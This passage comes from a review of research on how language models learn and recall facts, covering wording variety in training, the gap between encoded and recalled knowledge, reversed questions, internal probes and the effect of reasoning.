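|---|---|---|
| none | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| original, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| original and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| the same, plus other genres | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| other genres only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Training on paraphrases helped almost no more than repeating the original text, but retelling the material in other genres helped further. The model trained only on the other genres did best on the multiple-choice questions but worst at completing sentences close to the original text. In the main experiments, the advantage of other genres was small at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Famous entities appear in many genres, and this variety may help models learn about them more than synonyms do.

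### Variety with exposure held fixed

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) varied the number of templates per fact separately from the length of training. They trained a tiny model on 100 "facts", each a pair of arbitrary symbols. The ten templates were patterns of filler symbols with slots for the pair. Each fact appeared in one to nine templates during training and was tested in the others.

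Training on more varied templates slowed learning at first but gave better results in the end. When training was short, a moderate number of templates worked best. In some set-ups, models that had seen a fact in only one or two templates never recalled it in new ones, however long they trained. Too much variety, as well as too little, could therefore hurt recall of facts about entities with very few mentions.

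Training can also vary the form of the request. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy's training text contained only statements. The other's also gave each fact in four other forms, such as a question and an instruction. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all given as statements. The table shows each copy's percentage of correct answers on the new capitals.

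| Prompt | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |

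The two copies had been trained on the same sentences about the new capitals equally often, so the difference came from what they had learned earlier about other facts. Even the second copy's consistent accuracy across these prompts was at most 16.5%, because it usually failed on "X's capital is".

Earlier training helped even when the facts were false or weren't about capitals. The model gave 90.0% of the new capitals in the list form ("- Capital of X:") after earlier training on currencies, and 63.9% after earlier training on wrong capitals. When 5% of the facts also appeared in other request forms, accuracy on the rest in the list form was 38.1%, but it was only 0.3% when the extra versions were paraphrased statements. Training four times as long on statements alone left accuracy at zero.

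Other recent experiments also indicate that varied training text matters. The 2026 paper *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* compares two ways of teaching facts to Qwen3 models. After training on repeated statements, accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. After training on restatements, questions and implications, the gap was 3 to 4 points. The second method was also closer to the test because it included questions.

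Varied wording can also help when it comes after memorisation. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models memorised facts in one fixed form and were then briefly trained on 50 facts per relation in an ordinary wording. They could then recall 50 other memorised facts per relation in wordings they had not been trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li's model failed a similar test, perhaps because it had been trained only on uniform biographies, whereas these models had already been trained on ordinary text.

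Repetition may affect the speed of learning more than the final result. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), models of 20 to 210 million parameters learned to answer questions about people sooner when their biographies were repeated often, but final accuracy was similar for frequent and infrequent people, at about 80%. Some experiments don't separate repetition from varied wording. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) groups invented people by number of exposures but samples a new biography for every exposure, so people who appear more often usually have more varied descriptions.

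### Predictions for rare entities and rare names

Varied wording can't help a model learn a fact that appears too rarely in training. Chang and colleagues propose that a fact must appear often enough to pass a "learnability threshold", because exposures don't add up if the model forgets everything it gained from one before the next. They estimated the threshold by extending their forgetting curves beyond the steps they had measured, so its size is less certain than its existence. A model has to guess at facts that fall below the threshold. Zucchet and colleagues found that their model began to give confident wrong answers about unknown people at the same time as it learned facts about known ones.

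Based on the experiments, consistency should vary among rare entities above the threshold. A model may be consistent under rewording about a village that appears in a standard encyclopaedia sentence, because its training text contains similar sentences about thousands of famous places. It should be less consistent about a person who appears only in copies of one unusual text, even if that person is mentioned more often. Popularity would then be a poor guide to consistency unless researchers also measured how varied and how typical the text about each entity was.

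There is less evidence on names. No one seems to have trained a model on invented people who each go by several names while keeping the number of exposures fixed. The closest experiment is Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison of pronouns with full names. With five reworded biographies in a fixed order, their classifier could identify the start of the employer's name before any facts appeared for only 5.5% of people. When every sentence repeated the full name instead of using a pronoun, it could do so for 98.1%. Models seem to link a fact most easily to the name that appears beside it.

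If the same holds for aliases, a rare alias should work when the training text states facts beside it, or when the model has learned that it refers to the same entity as a more common name. This would also help explain why Nishida and colleagues found facts that a model could give only when the entity was named by an alias. *LMEnt* found a weak pattern consistent with this in real training text. Among facts that appeared more than ten times, those a model got right had a slightly larger share of mentions that named both subject and answer explicitly, instead of using an alias or pronoun. This is only a correlation, and the measure groups aliases with pronouns.

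These predictions may not carry over fully to current models. In most of the invented data, every person has the same few attributes, each with one answer, and most attributes are independent of the others. Real facts overlap, change and can be partly inferred from one another. Real text is also more varied, which is why *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language, far more than Allen-Zhu and Li's five biographies. Most of the tests also measure accuracy under one new wording rather than agreement among several.

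The strongest effects were found in models with fewer than 500 million parameters, and earlier training can shrink them. Jang and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had already been trained on a large amount of varied text. It correctly gave 60.3% of the new capitals in the list form without any special training for that form, whereas Pythia-410M had scored zero.

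## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model may fail a question because it never learned the fact, or because the question doesn't bring up what it learned. The clearest example of the second case comes from Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals. They added a fixed adjustment, based on the difference between statement prompts and list prompts, to the internal state of the Pythia-410M copy trained only on statements, just before it answered. Its accuracy in the list form ("- Capital of X:") rose from 0% to 92.1%. An adjustment taken from a separate model trained on birth years worked almost as well (91.0%). This second adjustment can't have contained the capitals, so the model must have stored them already.

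This method requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses only questions and answers to estimate how often those models fail to recall facts they have stored.

### Testing encoding and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which most models have probably seen in training. Gemini-2.5-Pro selected the facts, wrote ten tasks for each and used web search to check the questions. These are the tasks for a fact about the Scottish band Love and Money, whose bassist was Bobby Paterson:

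| Task | What the model receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| completion | the article's text, cut off just before Paterson's name | encoding |
| contextual question | the same text, ending in a question about the bassist | encoding |
| two direct questions | a question about the bassist, without the article's text | recall |
| two reversed questions | a question about which band Paterson helped to form | recall |
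| four multiple-choice questions | the direct and reversed questions with four options each | recognition |

Each of 13 models answered every task eight times, and another model graded the answers. A model passed a task if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of the two encoding tasks, and as known only if it passed all four recall questions.

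The researchers ran the recall questions with and without thinking, in which a model writes intermediate text before its answer. They measured encoding only without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts. The table shows results for seven models as percentages of facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
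| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Calderon and colleagues report that the leading models encode 95% to 98% of the facts, although GPT-5.2 falls below that range. With thinking turned off, Gemini-3-Pro encoded but failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts, and GPT-5 about a third. The researchers conclude that the main problem for leading models is now recall rather than missing knowledge.

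The paper's figures suggest that larger models recall a greater share of the facts they encode. Gemma3-1B recalled 6% of the facts it encoded, Gemma3-4B 24% and Gemma3-27B 47%. The paper nevertheless concludes that making a model larger increases what it encodes but doesn't necessarily improve recall. The larger models had more recall failures in total because they encoded many more facts.

### Rare facts and the scoring rules

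To study popularity, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

| | Popular | Rare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with or without thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

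A fact counts as recalled here only if the model answers correctly under two wordings in each direction, so recall is a form of consistent accuracy. The result is therefore good evidence that a recent model is less reliable across different questions about rare entities, which agrees with older studies of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that nearly all rare facts are stored and merely hard to reach, because the scoring rules alone could produce much of the pattern.

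Encoding requires one success in two tasks, while knowing a fact requires four in four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any task, with or without the article's text, and that the results are independent. The shares of facts it encodes and knows are then

encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known = 0.9⁴ = 66%

These are close to the results for the leading models, although recall in this example is no harder than completion.

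The same rules make the gap between popular and rare facts look small for encoding and large for recall. If the chance of passing each test is 95% for popular facts and 85% for rare ones, the model counts as encoding 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of rare ones, a gap of 2 points. It counts as knowing 81.5% and 52.2%, a gap of 29 points.

Real results aren't independent, since a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass another. This narrows the difference between the two rules but doesn't remove it. Raising the pass mark to 99% left encoding nearly complete in the leading models, so lucky samples don't explain the high figures. But even with the higher pass mark, one rule requires one success and the other requires four. It would be fairer to compare the contextual question with the direct question, since they are the same question with and without the article's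 text. The main results combine each of these with other tasks.

The article's text may also help a model infer an answer it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues filtered out facts that were easy to guess, but the examples in their instructions allow some strong hints. One acceptable passage describes a stadium in Athens that fell out of use in ancient times and, after restoration, hosted opening and closing ceremonies, where the answer is the first modern Olympics. Another describes a country singer's charting singles, and the answer is the Hot Country Songs chart.

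Gemma3-1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so most can't be easy to guess from context. But a stronger model can infer more from the same hints, so this result doesn't show how many GPT-5 could guess. Testing a model on similar passages about events after its training cutoff would give a better estimate, because it couldn't have stored the answers.

### Reversed questions

Many of the recall failures involve direction rather than wording. Models that learn "A is B" often fail when a question gives B and asks for A, a problem known as the reversal curse. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 answered both wordings of the direct question, which follows the article's direction, for 82.9% and both wordings of the reversed question for 74%. It answered all four questions correctly for about 65%, so about half of the facts it failed to recall were ones it could state under both direct wordings.

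If success in one direction had no connection with success in the other, GPT-5 would have passed all four questions for

0.829 × 0.74 = 61%

of the encoded facts. The actual figure is only slightly higher, so recall in one direction says little about recall in the other.

When the models only had to recognise the answer among four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble producing the reversed answer.

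Another explanation is that once "Love and Money" appears among the options, a model can recall the band's bassist and match him to the question, which uses the fact in its original direction. Choosing from a short list also takes less information than producing a name. Picking one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits, while picking one of 1,000 equally likely bands takes about 10. A model could therefore recognise an answer it has only partly learned.

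In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The models could judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce answers before they lost the ability to judge them. A model that recognizes a fact but cannot recall it may therefore have learned it only weakly, or may have learned it well but be unable to access it.

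GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference on basketball scores from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, but when shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Given one right and one wrong score, it would judge both correctly about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), assuming the two judgements are independent.

Recognition can also go wrong when a fact changes. After Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models produced the new answer but accepted both as correct.

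### Why rewording had no significant effect

Each WikiProfile question has two versions. One stays close to the article's wording, and the other is more conversational, as in "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?" Calderon and colleagues compared pass rates between the two versions for direct, reversed and multiple-choice questions. They made four comparisons for each of 13 models, both with and without thinking, for a total of 104 tests. They found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

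This is substantial evidence that neither style has a large general advantage, and it covers models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Part of the researchers' explanation is that recall gets harder as a question's wording departs from the text a model learned from. The evidence also counts against this, because models did about as well with the conversational wording, which departs further from the article.

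Two wordings can have the same pass rate even when the results for individual facts differ. Suppose a model is tested on 100 facts and passes 70 under both wordings, 10 only under the first, 10 only under the second and 10 under neither. Its pass rate is 80% for each wording, but the result changes for 20 facts. Counting the facts that pass under only one wording would reveal these changes.

The tests could also miss moderate differences in the averages. With the correction, a single difference would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant. For 2,150 facts and a pass rate near 80%, that means a difference of about 5 percentage points if the tests treated the two sets of results as separate samples.

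The result also depends on which questions were asked. Both wordings use an entity's ordinary name or a common short form, such as "Ebola" for "Ebola virus disease", so the result doesn't cover rare aliases. The researchers also discarded a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous, had several correct answers or could go out of date. This removes most of the multi-answer relations, time-sensitive facts and awkward templates that made models inconsistent in other studies.

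The WikiProfile result is compatible with the changes that Yu and colleagues found in GPT-5's correct answers, because they followed individual answers under deliberately difficult rewordings, while WikiProfile compares average results for two carefully checked wordings.

### Looking for hidden knowledge inside a model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts in models' internal states. They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones:

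knowledge score = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

By one definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal state ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers included two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When the answers were scored by the model's probability of producing them, the right answer scored higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised this to five, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored the right answer higher in all eight.

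Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the classifier's knowledge score was 40% higher than the best output-based method's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

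These results fit the claim that models store more facts than they output, but they don't show that another wording would get a model to give the answer. The definition averages over all paraphrases of a question, while the experiment used only one to save resources.

The classifier may also respond to something other than the stored fact. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that models' internal representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) question how much knowledge is hidden. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises, and the model answered "yes" every time. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a classifier that read its internal state.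 Changing the score difference required for a "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the internal state.

That explanation doesn't carry over directly to *Inside-Out*. Its knowledge score depends only on how the answers to one question are ranked, so changing the threshold for "yes" would make no difference. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote free answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as internal classifiers did. This finding is more relevant because it suggests that a classifier might learn what right answers tend to look like instead of detecting knowledge of a particular fact. Their main tests involved logic, so it isn't clear how much of *Inside-Out*'s result for factual questions this explains.

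### What thinking adds

If a model recalls a fact only after thinking, it must have stored the fact or enough related information to infer it, because thinking adds no outside information. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but didn't otherwise know, compared with at most 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mainly helps models reach stored facts.

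Some of the recovery may come from a second attempt rather than from thinking. A fact counts as unknown if even one question falls just below the pass mark, and the model might pass that question on another try without thinking. Encoded facts are probably closer to the pass mark, so they would benefit more from a retry. Repeating the questions without thinking would show how large this effect is.

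Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, but the model had also missed more of the rare facts without thinking. Thinking recovered about 55% of the missed rare facts and 73% of the missed popular ones. For GPT-5, thinking added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

Thinking also made the Gemini and GPT-5 models give right answers more consistently when asked the same question several times. The larger Gemma models, however, weren't trained to think. When a prompt told them to reason step by step, they became more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to be right nearly every time.

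In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps even with questions that need no deduction. They found two causes in Gemini-2.5-Flash:

- **Extra computation.** They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. More filler helped only up to a point.
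- **Related facts.** Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. It also succeeded with reasoning switched off when the researchers supplied the related facts from its reasoning, without the statement that gave the answer.

Davidson and colleagues, however, found that greater reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models answered correctly. Unlike the other two studies, which compared thinking with no thinking, theirs compared levels of effort. Their questions were also about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, where related facts may not help much. The kind of reasoning may matter as well as the amount. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning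 by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve that reasoning.

Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer if it recalls false facts along the way. On EntityQuestions, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered correctly 71.1% of the time when all the checked facts in its reasoning were true, but 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Question difficulty accounts for part of this difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.
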